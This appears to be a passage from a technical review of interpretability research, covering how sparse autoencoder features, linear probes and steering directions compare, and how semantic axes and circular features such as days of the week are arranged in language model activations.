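Each column of W_dec is the direction of one SAE feature, and the columns together form the dictionary. The dictionary has many more features than the activation has entries. One public SAE for Gemma-2-2B, for example, has 16,384 features for activations with 2,304 entries. Training minimises

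‖h − ĥ‖² + λS(z),

where the first term is the reconstruction error and S(z) is a penalty that discourages the SAE from using many features at once.

The function σ prevents negative strengths. SAEs differ mainly in how they make most strengths exactly zero. The original design sets negative numbers to zero and uses the sum of the strengths as the penalty (an L1 penalty). TopK SAEs keep the k largest strengths for each activation and set the rest to zero, so they need no penalty. JumpReLU SAEs set a strength to zero unless it exceeds a threshold learned for each feature.

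Suppose the activation is (3, 4) and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE can rebuild the activation exactly with the first two features, at strengths 3 and 4, or with the third alone, at strength 5. The sparsity penalty is lower for the third feature alone, whether it counts active features (1 instead of 2) or adds up their strengths (5 instead of 7). The lower penalty doesn't show whether the model stores one property here or two.

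A feature's encoder row can be used as a probe, and its decoder column as a steering direction. The two can point in different directions because the encoder row, like the "cat" probe with "happy", must not respond to other features whose directions overlap with its own. A feature's strength can't be negative, so a single feature usually covers only one end of an axis. A bad-to-good axis needs at least one feature for each end, or a probe that combines several.

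### SAE probes on 113 datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested such probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as predicting whether a headline made the front page or whether one sentence follows from another. They used Gemma-2-9B and repeated the main experiments on Llama-3.1-8B. The Gemma SAEs came from a public collection that Google DeepMind released with the paper *Gemma Scope* (2024).

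To build a probe, they passed the activation at each text's last token through the SAE. They kept the k features whose average strengths differed most between the positive and negative texts, the simplest of the rules for choosing neurons described above. They then fitted a logistic regression with an L1 penalty on those k strengths. They used k = 16 for probes that are easy to interpret and k = 128 for accuracy.

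Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether SAE probes would help a practitioner who already has five other methods: logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. For each dataset, they chose the method that scored best on validation data, with and without SAE probes among the options. They then checked whether including SAE probes raised the chosen method's AUROC on separate test data.

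With plenty of balanced data, the selection rule chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average score fell slightly. A good set of features should help most when data are poor, so the researchers also tried between 2 and 1,024 training examples, and between 5% and 95% positive examples. Adding SAE probes gave no meaningful improvement at any setting, even though the rule chose them for up to 40 datasets. The researchers also flipped up to half of the training labels. Wrong labels make validation scores unreliable, so for this test they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, and the SAE probe again gave no improvement.

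The last condition used eight datasets whose test texts differed from the training texts, for example by being in another language or by naming cartoon characters instead of historical figures. Logistic regression generalised better than the SAE probe overall. On the task of detecting the phrase "living room", a single SAE feature had an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after translation into French. The feature doesn't fire on the French phrase at all, although its description is "mentions of living rooms". Dropping the features that a language model classified as irrelevant raised the AUROC by just 0.02 to 0.05 on two of the three datasets examined, so most of the loss came from relevant features that didn't generalise.

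SAE features did help to find flaws in the data. One feature distinguished ChatGPT's writing from human writing with an AUROC of 0.82 but fired mainly on full stops. The ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. Kantamneni and colleagues could also have learned this from logistic regression, which responded most to punctuation too when they ran it over a large body of text. SAEs had a clearer advantage on a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, where a vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels. On the disputed sentences, one SAE feature agreed with the vote much more often than logistic regression did. A probe with thousands of weights can learn to imitate labelling errors more easily than a probe that uses a single feature.

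### When SAE probes seem to win

Bricken and colleagues reported in 2024 that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones at detecting text about bioweapons. Their SAE probes used each feature's highest strength anywhere in the text, not just its strength at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this method on 60 of their datasets, the share on which SAE probes beat the baselines rose from 2.2% to 19.6%.

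But the SAE probes could now use every token, while the baselines still used only the last. Bricken and colleagues had tried to correct for this by taking the highest value of each raw coordinate across the text, which is a weak baseline because single coordinates of the residual stream mean little. Kantamneni and colleagues instead trained a probe with two vectors, one that sets each token's weight and one that scores the tokens. When both the SAE probes and the baselines could use either the last token or the whole text, the SAE probes' share of wins fell to 8.7%. Another positive result, by Gallifant and colleagues on safety-related datasets, also came from comparing SAE probes that used the whole text with baselines that didn't.

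Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that their negative result has limits. Probing is only a proxy for how useful SAEs are, and even a dictionary of the model's true features might give a probe only a small advantage. More work on the SAE probes might improve them, though a fair comparison would put the same work into the baselines. In a comparison of eight SAE designs, newer ones did slightly better than older ones, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

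### Detection and steering in AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with other methods for detecting and steering concepts. It used 500 concepts per layer, taken from the automatic descriptions of Gemma Scope features on the website Neuronpedia. GPT-4o mini wrote replies that contained each concept. Each method got 144 training examples per concept, half of them positive. The test set included difficult negative examples that used a related word in a different sense.

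To test steering, they changed the activations of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B while the models followed unrelated instructions. A language model gave each reply three ratings from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a single 0 gives 0.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
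|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Direction trained for both tasks (ReFT-r1) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| SAE feature that supplied the description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The features that the descriptions came from were poor at detecting the concepts described. Choosing the best feature with labelled examples solved most of this problem, which suggests that the descriptions were more at fault than the dictionary. Wu and colleagues agree that poor descriptions explain part of the result. Even with the best feature, the SAE did no better than a classifier that only counts words, the kind of text-only control discussed earlier. A language model wrote the texts, and their vocabulary evidently made many concepts easy to identify,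 so even the high scores at the top of the table are weak evidence that a method detects meaning.

The feature chosen for detection steered slightly worse than the original feature, and the linear probe steered worse than the mean difference. This fits Sadeghi and Becker's finding that the best direction for detecting a concept is poor for changing it.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) tried to improve steering with SAEs by replacing the automatic feature descriptions. They measured how often each feature fired in posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums and matched it to the tags that users had given the posts, such as "baseball". Steering Gemma-2-9B with these features worked less well than prompting, but on several forums it worked about as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains few parameters and scored 0.615 in AxBench.

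This shows that AxBench underestimated some SAE features, but the comparison favors them. Jørgensen and Hansen kept the 50 best matches between features and tags for each forum, whereas the other methods in AxBench had to handle whatever concepts they were given. Someone who needs an axis for a particular property can't substitute another property just because the dictionary has a good feature for it. The simpler tags also improved the scores for prompting.

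### Broad concepts and correlated ones

Whether a question can be answered is a property that takes different forms in different kinds of text. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, looked for this property in Gemma 2's activations. They chose the SAE features that individually best predicted it on SQuAD, a dataset of passages with questions that the passage may or may not answer. These features reached an accuracy of about 0.8 on new SQuAD questions, compared with about 0.9 for a linear probe.

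The autoencoder features and the probe both transferred unevenly. At the later of the two layers tested, both did well on equations with an unknown variable. The probe did badly on questions about celebrities, half of whom were invented, while a few of the features did considerably better. The features did poorly on yes-or-no questions about a passage. The dictionary contained good features for several of these datasets, but searching on SQuAD didn't find them. Adding more features improved accuracy on SQuAD, but on the other datasets it did no better than the best single feature. So a dictionary may contain a feature that generalises, but labelled examples from one domain aren't enough to identify it.

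Researchers also hope that SAEs will separate properties that tend to occur together. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated about 382,000 sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and could control how often any two values, such as positive sentiment and science, occurred together. They trained SAEs and probes on activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, then measured how well the best feature or probe for each value correlated with that value's label in test sentences.

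Probes did best, usually by a wide margin, until the correlation between the two properties in the training data reached about 0.9. Beyond that, too few sentences have one property without the other for a probe to learn the difference. One kind of SAE, trained on the differences between the activations of paired sentences, started with a lower score but kept it even at a perfect correlation. Training this SAE requires knowing which sentences to pair, which is a form of supervision.

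The ordinary SAEs separated the concepts in the sense that most features tracked only one. But each concept was spread over many features, and a sparse probe generally needed about 10 of them before its score stopped improving. Steering with the top feature for one concept still often changed others, so a feature that responds to a single property in the input can have several effects on the output.

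### Training again with another seed

SAEs have a source of instability that simpler methods lack. SAE training starts from random weights and can end at many different solutions. The mean difference has no random starting point, and logistic regression with a penalty on squared weights has a single best solution for a given set of examples.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested how many features two SAEs share when trained on the same data in the same order. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 features on the output of one MLP layer of Pythia-160M. They then paired the features one to one to maximize the average cosine similarity, once using the encoder vectors and once using the decoder vectors. A feature counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosines were at least 0.7, an angle of at most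 46 degrees. Only 42% of the features were shared. When they trained seven more SAEs, about 35% of one SAE's features still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. For SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, 30% of the features were shared.

SAEs shared a smaller fraction of their features when they had larger dictionaries or kept more features active at once. They shared more when trained for longer, and SAEs with an L1 penalty shared more than TopK ones. This helps explain why earlier researchers, who used smaller, L1-penalized SAEs on GPT-2, found that over 90% of features were shared.

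A feature can have a clear description and still not recur in another SAE. One feature fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well, but its assigned match in the other SAE had a cosine similarity to it of only 0.10. Paulo and Belrose also learned from the DeepMind team that all the Gemma Scope SAEs started from the same seed. Researchers who use this collection to match features between layers may therefore find more agreement than they would with independently trained SAEs.

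Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and calculated how often each feature reappeared. The average was about 75%, but few features were near it, because many recurred in nearly every SAE and a smaller group recurred in almost none. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 42% and 30% above, because they used a different model and a different part of the network, and required only decoder directions to match.

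The unstable features fired on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones, and tended to respond to spelling, punctuation or word fragments. Removing them did little damage to the reconstruction or the model's predictions, even when four times as many were removed to make up for their rarity. A researcher looking for a broad semantic property would more often want the stable features.

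Even the unstable features, taken together, occupy much the same part of activation space in every SAE. For example, suppose one SAE has features along the three coordinate axes and another has features along (2, 2, 1)/3, (−2, 1, 2)/3 and (1, −2, 2)/3. No feature in one has a cosine similarity above 0.67 with any feature in the other, so none counts as shared. But both sets span the same three dimensions, so any axis that is a weighted sum of one SAE's features is also a weighted sum of the other's. A probe that combines several features may therefore be much more stable than the individual features.

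### Massive activations

In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that the most important features in several models were less reproducible than randomly chosen ones. They ranked features by how much the model's loss rose when they set each one to zero. In GPT-2, on average 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in an SAE trained with another seed, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

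The cause is massive activations, extremely large values that appear in a few coordinates at a few tokens, often the first. They can make a single direction account for up to 99.9% of the variance. Suppose that this direction is (1, 0) and the activation is (100, 0). An SAE can reconstruct it with one feature along (1, 0) at strength 100. It can also use two features, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each at strength 83.3, because their second coordinates cancel. If a TopK SAE has room for both features, training doesn't favor the first solution. Infinitely many pairs work like the second, so each seed learns a different one.

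The example also shows why these features seem important. Removing one of the pair changes the rebuilt activation to (50, 66.7) or (50, −66.7), which adds a large error in a direction where the activation was zero. In the four models where Delisle and Tan tested this, such errors outside the dominant direction accounted for 88% to 100% of the damage from removing a feature. An L1 penalty favours the single feature, because a total strength of 100 is penalised less than 167. Adding a small L1 penalty to a TopK SAE on GPT-2 raised the recurring share of its top 50 features from 6% to 95%.

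To fix this, Delisle and Tan remove the dominant direction before training and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the recurrence of the top 50 features from 4–40% to 73–99.5%. For an existing SAE, dropping features that overlap with this direction from the ranking works nearly as well.

Massive activations also make reconstructions look better than they are. An SAE on Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction, where most information about the text would be.

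This problem doesn't explain the other weaknesses of SAEs. After the correction, only 44% to 68% of all the features in a dictionary recurred. The correction changed the accuracy of sparse probes by less than one percentage point on average in every model. The problem hardly affected Gemma 2, which most of the probing and steering experiments above used.

### Changing the size of the dictionary

Researchers also have to choose how many features an SAE has, and no number is obviously right. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 features. They inserted features from a larger SAE into a smaller one and checked whether the reconstruction improved. Features unlike any in the smaller SAE (a cosine similarity below 0.7) tended to improve it because they added information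 the smaller SAE had missed. Features similar to existing ones tended to make it worse because they added the same information twice, but they could replace the existing ones.

Some of these replacements are narrower versions of a single feature. In earlier work by Bricken and colleagues, a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into separate features for letters, digits and encoded plain text in a larger SAE. Other replacements combine several features. To describe three shapes in three colours, a small SAE may learn three features for colour and three for shape, with two active for each coloured shape. A larger one can learn all nine combinations, such as "blue square", with one active at a time. The second solution scores better on sparsity although it contains no new information.

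Leask and colleagues took such combinations apart by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. A feature for Einstein, for example, split into parts for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They conclude that larger SAEs don't converge on a set of basic units and recommend trying several sizes for each task.

A semantic axis can be more stable than a single feature when a larger dictionary replaces separate colour and shape features with combined ones such as "blue square". Suppose the direction for each combined feature is simply the sum of its colour and shape directions. Then the average of the three blue features minus the average of the three red ones is exactly blue minus red, because the shape directions cancel. The large dictionary therefore gives the same colour axis as the small one, provided that the researcher finds and includes all six features. Using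 only "blue square" and "red circle" would mix shape into the axis.

### Using a dictionary on another model

Because a chat model keeps its base model's coordinates, researchers can apply the base model's SAE to it directly. *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* (Kissane et al., 2024) tested this by replacing the chat model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction of them. In Mistral-7B, the base model's SAE raised the chat model's loss by 0.10, slightly more than the 0.08 from an SAE trained on the chat model, but it explained less of the variance (61% compared with 69%).

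*Gemma Scope* reports the same pattern for Gemma 2. It suggests this may be because fine-tuning mostly changes how strongly the model uses existing features, and the few new features it adds have little influence on next-token prediction. The base model's SAE might therefore have a low loss but still miss an axis that fine-tuning created, such as one for refusing requests.

SAEs trained on a base model sometimes fail on its fine-tuned version. In experiments by Kissane and colleagues, where transfer usually worked, the first version of Gemma 2B was an exception, perhaps because fine-tuning had changed its weights more. SAEs also failed on tokens with unusually large activations. These were under 1% of the total, but their errors spread, so the researchers left them out of much of the analysis. *DLM-Scope* (2026) tested Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked tokens instead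 of writing from left to right. At five layers, SAEs trained on the base model worked about as well as those trained on the fine-tuned model, but at the deepest layer they did not.

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fit a map between two separately trained models and then use it to transfer an SAE from one to the other. A later section covers this method.

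### A small case: abstract and concrete in Gemma 3

One exploratory experiment shows why SAEs are appealing for studying axes and how easily word choice can mislead. A researcher ran ten prompts per category through the very small model Gemma 3 270M and recorded which of about 16,000 SAE features fired. One abstract prompt was "A nuance of the debate over immigration policy is", and one concrete prompt was "One of the molecules that makes up limestone is".

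No single feature stood for "abstract" or "concrete". The abstract prompts activated features that seemed to concern qualifications and problems, while the concrete prompts activated features for physical composition and geology. The two sets of prompts shared nearly half of their features at layer 5 but had mostly separated by layer 9.

The researcher then compared five pairs of opposites by their Jaccard similarity, which is the number of features that fire for both sides divided by the number that fire for either. The similarity was 0.102 for abstract and concrete, 0.083 for social and non-social, and also low for formal and informal. It was 0.28 to 0.29 for positive and negative and for animate and inanimate. The researcher concluded that the first three pairs have a special status in the model. Different features fired for each pair, so the researcher also concluded that the model represents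 them independently.

Word choice alone could produce all of these results. The two example prompts share almost no words except "of", "the" and "is". A feature for geology fires on "limestone" whether or not the model represents concreteness, and a classifier that counts words could tell "nuance", "debate" and "policy" from "molecules" without error. If the positive and negative prompts were more alike in wording, their features would overlap more. The features for different pairs of opposites would also differ because the prompts were about different things. The researcher raises the possibility that large gaps in vocabulary explain the separation, and the confidence intervals can't rule it out, since they only measure how much the result would vary with similar prompts.

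Overlap also doesn't measure how good an axis is. Suppose features A and B fire on every text, with strengths of 3 and 1 on positive texts and 1 and 3 on negative ones. Their Jaccard similarity is 1, the highest possible, yet A minus B separates the texts perfectly. Positive and negative could therefore have a clearer axis in Gemma than abstract and concrete do.

A fairer test would measure the overlap between two sets of abstract prompts on different subjects. If that overlap were also about 0.1, the low figure would reflect the subjects rather than abstraction. The prompts could also keep the same noun and change the rest, as in "A nuance of the debate over limestone quarries is" and "One of the minerals in this limestone is". A probe trained on some nouns should then work on others. Repeating the analysis with a second SAE would show whether the same kinds of features reappear, and steering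 with those features would show whether they affect what the model writes.

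## How are axes arranged, and when is one line not enough?

In the experiment on Gemma 3 270M, researchers concluded that the model represents different pairs of opposites independently. But researchers who compared axes with human ratings found that axes such as kind to cruel and soft to hard overlap, much as people's judgments do, and that a few directions account for a large share of what many axes measure. Some concepts, such as the days of the week, don't fit on a line.

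### Three dimensions in people's ratings

In the 1950s, the psychologist Charles Osgood and his colleagues asked people to rate words on scales between two opposites, such as soft and hard or fast and slow. Psychologists call this method the semantic differential. Ratings on different scales correlate. For example, people tend to rate soft things as kind and strong things as big. Across many countries and dozens of scales, three dimensions captured most of the variation: evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (active or passive).

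Principal component analysis (PCA), which Zou and colleagues used to find axes, can also measure how much the scales share. The first component captures as much of the variation as possible, and each later component captures as much as possible of what remains. If two scales have equal variance and correlate at 0.6, the first component is proportional to their average and captures (1 + 0.6)/2 = 80% of the variance. If the scales didn't correlate, each component would capture 50%.

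### The same dimensions in token embeddings

Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, looked for this structure in token embeddings, the fixed vectors a model assigns to tokens before the first layer. They compared the embeddings with a survey in which 1,750 people in the United States rated 360 words, with about 24 ratings per word on each scale. They kept 28 of the scales and the 301 words that were single tokens, and built each axis from ten antonym pairs by the averaging described earlier.

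In three Gemma-3 models, the words' positions on an axis correlated with people's ratings at 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the axis. Two axes also tended to have a higher cosine when people's ratings on the same two scales were more positively correlated, with a correlation of 0.76 in the 12-billion-parameter model. Many pairs of axes were nearly at right angles, but many others had cosines between 0.1 and 0.3, well above chance in a space with that many dimensions.

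Three components accounted for 40% to 55% of the variance in the words' scores; they would have accounted for 11% if the 28 scores had been uncorrelated. The first ran from bad to good and the third roughly from calm to excited. The second was close to potency, but it ran from words like "plain" to words like "spicy" and "fiery", so the researchers described it as "vibrancy". The survey's second component was also mixed. The slow–fast and passive–active scales contributed most to it, but its extreme words were "lazy" and "soft" at one end and "sword" and "army" at the other.

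Kozlowski and colleagues also tried reducing the overlap between concepts with the transformation behind Park and colleagues' causal inner product. This lowered the axes' average correlation with human ratings by about 20%, so some of the overlap seems to reflect how people use the words.

### Middle layers

Token embeddings resemble the older word vectors, so it is not very surprising that they contain human associations. In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) studied the activations in which most researchers look for axes. They put each of the 360 words into four prompts, such as a request to define it, and averaged the activations. They used layer 8 of Llama 3.2 3B and layer 40 of Llama 3.1 70B, and repeated the analysis in two Qwen3 models. On 32 axes, the correlations with human ratings ranged from just over 0.3 to over 0.8.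 They chose the layers after seeing where the structure was clearest, so these correlations may be slightly too high.

In both Llama models, three components explained over 70% of the variance in the words' scores. This figure depends partly on which words were scored. If most of the pleasant things on the list are soft, scores for pleasantness and softness will correlate even if the two axes are at right angles. Kozlowski and Boutyline therefore also analysed the 32 axis vectors themselves. Three components explained over 45% of the variance in these vectors in the 3B model and over 33% in the 70B model, compared with the 9.4% (3/32) expected if the axes were all at right angles.

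Random directions in these spaces would give about 11%, so chance doesn't explain the result. A stricter comparison would use axes built from random pairs of words, because activations vary far more in some directions than in others, which is enough to make unrelated axes overlap. But this uneven variation wouldn't explain why the axes that overlap most are the ones that people also associate with each other.

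The first component matched people's good–bad dimension. The second and third did not match well individually, but the three components together spanned nearly the same space as the survey's. This can happen because PCA orders components by variance, so when two dimensions have similar variance, a small change in the data can rotate the components. Suppose people's second and third components are potency and activity, while a model's are potency plus activity and potency minus activity. Each of the model's components then correlates at only 0.71 with potency, but the two together determine potency and activity exactly.

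Kozlowski and Boutyline used canonical correlation analysis, which computes the weighted combinations of components on each side that correlate most strongly, and found high correlations in all three dimensions. Because the combinations are fitted to maximize correlation, even unrelated data would typically give a top correlation of 0.4 to 0.5 with 32 axes and three components per side. The other two correlations would be much lower, so three high values are good evidence of a shared subspace.

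### Spillover

When two axes overlap, steering along one also moves the activation along the other. A push of length s along one axis changes the projection onto the other by s times their cosine similarity. For example, if beautiful–ugly and soft–hard have a cosine similarity of 0.4, a push of 5 towards "beautiful" is also a push of 2 towards "soft". This follows from the definition of a projection, so the experiment had to test whether the model's answers also change.

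Kozlowski and Boutyline asked the models whether they associated a word, such as "piano", more with "soft" or "hard". Both times the word appeared, they added a vector along another axis, such as beautiful–ugly, to its activation, scaled to a third of the activation's length. The answer shifted more when the cosine between that axis and the soft–hard axis was higher. Kozlowski and colleagues had found the same pattern when they changed token embeddings. In the smallest Gemma model, the most closely aligned pairs shifted the probabilities by about 10 percentage points.

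Steering along an axis caused much weaker spillover in the 70B Llama than in the 3B one, but it also had a much weaker effect on the axis's own scale. The weaker spillover therefore doesn't show that the larger model separates the concepts better.

Researchers can use the cosines between axes to predict side effects before steering. They could also remove the part of "beautiful" that lies along "soft", but the new axis would be further from the concept if softness is part of what people mean by "beautiful". Because axes overlap, a mean-difference probe for one good–bad property will also partly detect others. This may be why the preference direction of Gilg and colleagues also separated true statements from false ones. Kozlowski and Boutyline suggest that properties such as true–false and safe–dangerous may share a few dimensions, which would make models easier to audit. This overlap would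 also make it harder to tell which property a probe has detected.

### Axes found without choosing opposites

In all these studies, researchers chose the opposites first. Another method is to collect vectors for many items, run PCA on them and name the components afterwards. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) did this with characters in *The Assistant Axis*. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, such as editor or ghost. For each role, they averaged the activations over the replies that another model judged to be in character. Between 4 and 19 components, depending on the model, accounted for 70% of the variance among the role vectors.

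In all three models, the first component ran from fantastical or dramatic characters, such as bards and ghosts, to roles like reviewer and consultant. The default assistant persona lay almost at the reviewer and consultant end. Because the models' activations differ in size, Lu and colleagues compared the components by how closely each role's vector aligned with them. For the first component, these alignments correlated at over 0.92 between every pair of models. In Qwen and Llama, the second component ran roughly from collective beings, such as swarms, to individuals, and the correlation between the two models was 0.89. Each model's correlation with Gemma on this component was below 0.61. For the third component, the correlation was 0.56 between Qwen and Llama and close to zero between either of them and Gemma.

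The later components may have rotated, as they did for word ratings. Lu and colleagues compared components one at a time, so all three models may still share the same three-dimensional space. A list of roles with fewer mythical beings might also give a different first component. Gemma's base model gave nearly the same components as its chat model, but it was run on the chat model's replies, so the text may account for some of the similarity.

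The first component is not guaranteed to have the same meaning in other models, so Lu and colleagues recommend using a mean difference for them, which is the average activation of the default assistant minus the average of the role vectors. In their three models, this direction and the first component had a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer.

They also used the mean difference, v, to keep models close to the assistant persona. Whenever an activation's projection fell below a threshold τ, they raised it to τ:

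h ← h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0).

With τ = 5 and v of length 1, an activation with a projection of 2 gets 3v added, while one with a projection of 6 stays the same. Applying this at several layers reduced harmful replies to role-play jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering performance on four benchmarks. But distance from the assistant only moderately predicts harm. Models gave harmful replies more often when playing a demon than when playing an angel, though the two roles are about equally far from the assistant, so telling them apart takes at least one more dimension.

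In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions. They averaged the activations for each emotion, subtracted the average over all emotions, and applied PCA to the resulting vectors. The first component explained 26% of the variance and ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism. The second explained 15% and separated calm, reflective states from angry or playful ones. For the 45 emotions that also had human ratings, the first component correlated with pleasantness at 0.81 and the second with arousal at 0.66. Depending on the layer, arousal was spread over the second and third components, so here too the later components were less well defined.

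Sofroniew and colleagues don't find this surprising and expect that a simple embedding of the stories, or even of the emotion words, might give a similar arrangement. The same caution applies to the role vectors, because a bard and a consultant write very different text. Steering gives better evidence that the model uses the emotion vectors. Adding the "blissful" vector at the description of an activity raised a 50% chance that Claude would choose that activity to about 77%, while adding the "hostile" vector lowered it to about 15%.

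### Axes from brain recordings

In *Brain-Grounded Axes for Reading and Steering LLM States*, Andric (2025) looked for axes outside the model, in magnetoencephalography (MEG) recordings of 12 people listening to 60 stories. MEG measures the magnetic fields that brain activity produces. Andric measured how synchronized the signals at different sensors were, used a regression to predict this pattern of synchrony for each word, and split the predicted patterns into 20 statistically independent axes.

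The strongest correlations with people's ratings of words were −0.128 for concreteness, 0.114 for pleasantness and 0.084 for arousal, so no axis explained as much as 2% of the variance in these ratings. One axis also distinguished words for living things from other words, by about half a standard deviation. The strongest correlation overall, 0.51, was with how common a word is, but word frequency was one of the regression's inputs. When Andric left frequency out, the closest new axis correlated at only 0.19 with the original.

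The other inputs were part of speech and changes in a GPT model's embeddings. Leaving out the embeddings gave axes that correlated at 0.82 to 0.95 with the originals, which Andric takes as evidence that the axes don't simply recover the language model's own features. But frequency and part of speech, which researchers can get from text, were therefore enough to produce most of the structure. Steering the small model TinyLlama along the frequency axis changed how common its words were, though steering along the mean difference between common and rare words had almost twice the effect.

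### Days of the week on a circle

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) defines when a concept needs more than one dimension. Latitude and longitude take up two dimensions, but a researcher can treat them as separate axes because they vary independently. Dog breeds may take up many dimensions, but as separate features that are never active together. Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if no rotation and shift can split it in either of these ways. A circle is irreducible. On a circle of radius 1, a horizontal position of 0.6 leaves only 0.8 and −0.8 as possible vertical positions, so the two coordinates aren't independent.

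To find such features, they grouped SAE features that pointed in similar directions and looked at the part of the activations that each group reconstructed. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each lay in order around a circle, as did the days and months in Mistral 7B. They found few other interpretable shapes, and didn't know whether such shapes are rare or their method missed them.

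They then tested whether models use the circles to complete sentences such as "Two days from Monday is". They trained a circular probe, a pair of linear probes that predict cos(2πk/7) and sin(2πk/7), where k is the day's number. They moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. GPT-2 also has the circle but got only 8 of 49 weekday questions right, so a model can have a circle without being able to calculate with it.

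### What a linear probe reads from a circle

Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1. The table shows their scores along two directions in the circle's plane, one pointing towards Monday and one towards the middle of the weekend. The last column shows the predictions of a linear regression trained to output the day's number, from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday.

| Day | Towards Monday | Towards the weekend | Predicted number |
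|---|---|---|---|
| Monday (0) | 1.00 | 0.22 | 2.0 |
| Tuesday (1) | 0.62 | −0.62 | 0.8 |
| Wednesday (2) | −0.22 | −1.00 | 1.2 |
| Thursday (3) | −0.90 | −0.62 | 3.0 |
| Friday (4) | −0.90 | 0.22 | 4.8 |
| Saturday (5) | −0.22 | 0.90 | 5.2 |
| Sunday (6) | 0.62 | 0.90 | 4.0 |

The direction towards Monday orders the days by their distance from Monday but can't distinguish Tuesday from Sunday. The weekend direction separates Saturday and Sunday from the other days perfectly. A researcher who was only looking for a weekend axis would find one with an AUROC of 1 and have no reason to suspect a circle. In this plane, a linear probe can separate any run of consecutive days from the rest, but not Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other four. (A probe on real activations might still manage it by using dimensions outside the plane.)

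The regression is the most misleading of the three. Its predictions correlate at 0.81 with the true numbers, as high as the better correlations in the studies of word ratings, yet they put Monday after Wednesday and Sunday before Friday. Plotting the predictions against the true numbers would reveal the problem. A circular probe has two outputs that together give an angle, which identifies every day.

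No choice of training examples will make one line preserve the order of a circle. This differs from the case of the two truth directions found by Bürger and colleagues, where a single direction works if the training data include negated statements.

Steering along a straight line also causes problems. The midpoint between Monday and Thursday is only 0.22 of the circle's radius from the centre, far from every day. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared straight paths with a smooth curve through the days' average activations at layer 28 of LLaMA-3.1-8B. As they moved the activation along the curve, the model's most likely answer changed one day at a time. Along the straight path, the probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and sometimes unrelated words became more likely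 than any day.

Activations for a concept can lie along a curve even when the concept has a clear beginning and end. Wurgaft and colleagues compared distances between activations with distances between the model's output probabilities for letters of the alphabet and people's ages. The two sets of distances correlated at 0.999 for both concepts when they measured activation distance along the curve, but at 0.71 for letters and 0.36 for ages when they measured it in a straight line.

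### A ring or seven points?

Engels and colleagues found some evidence that the space between the seven days is meaningful, which a smooth curve through the points doesn't show by itself. In Mistral 7B, "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday, which suggests that positions between days may represent times of day.

*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this in LLaMA-3.1-8B and found similar shifts, but of at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of about the same size. In sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", steering the activation halfway to the next day changed the predicted time by about a minute. An equally strong push along an early–late direction outside the circle's plane changed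 it by one to two hours. Time of day therefore has its own axis, almost at right angles to that plane.

Prompts that left the day uncertain didn't produce activations between the days on the circle either. With prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", activations moved towards the centre of the circle while staying roughly in line with one of the two days. When Gupta and colleagues steered around the circle at layer 2, the output barely changed near each day but changed quickly between days. At layer 28, where Wurgaft and colleagues had steered, the change was smoother, probably because activations so close to the output translate almost directly into word probabilities.

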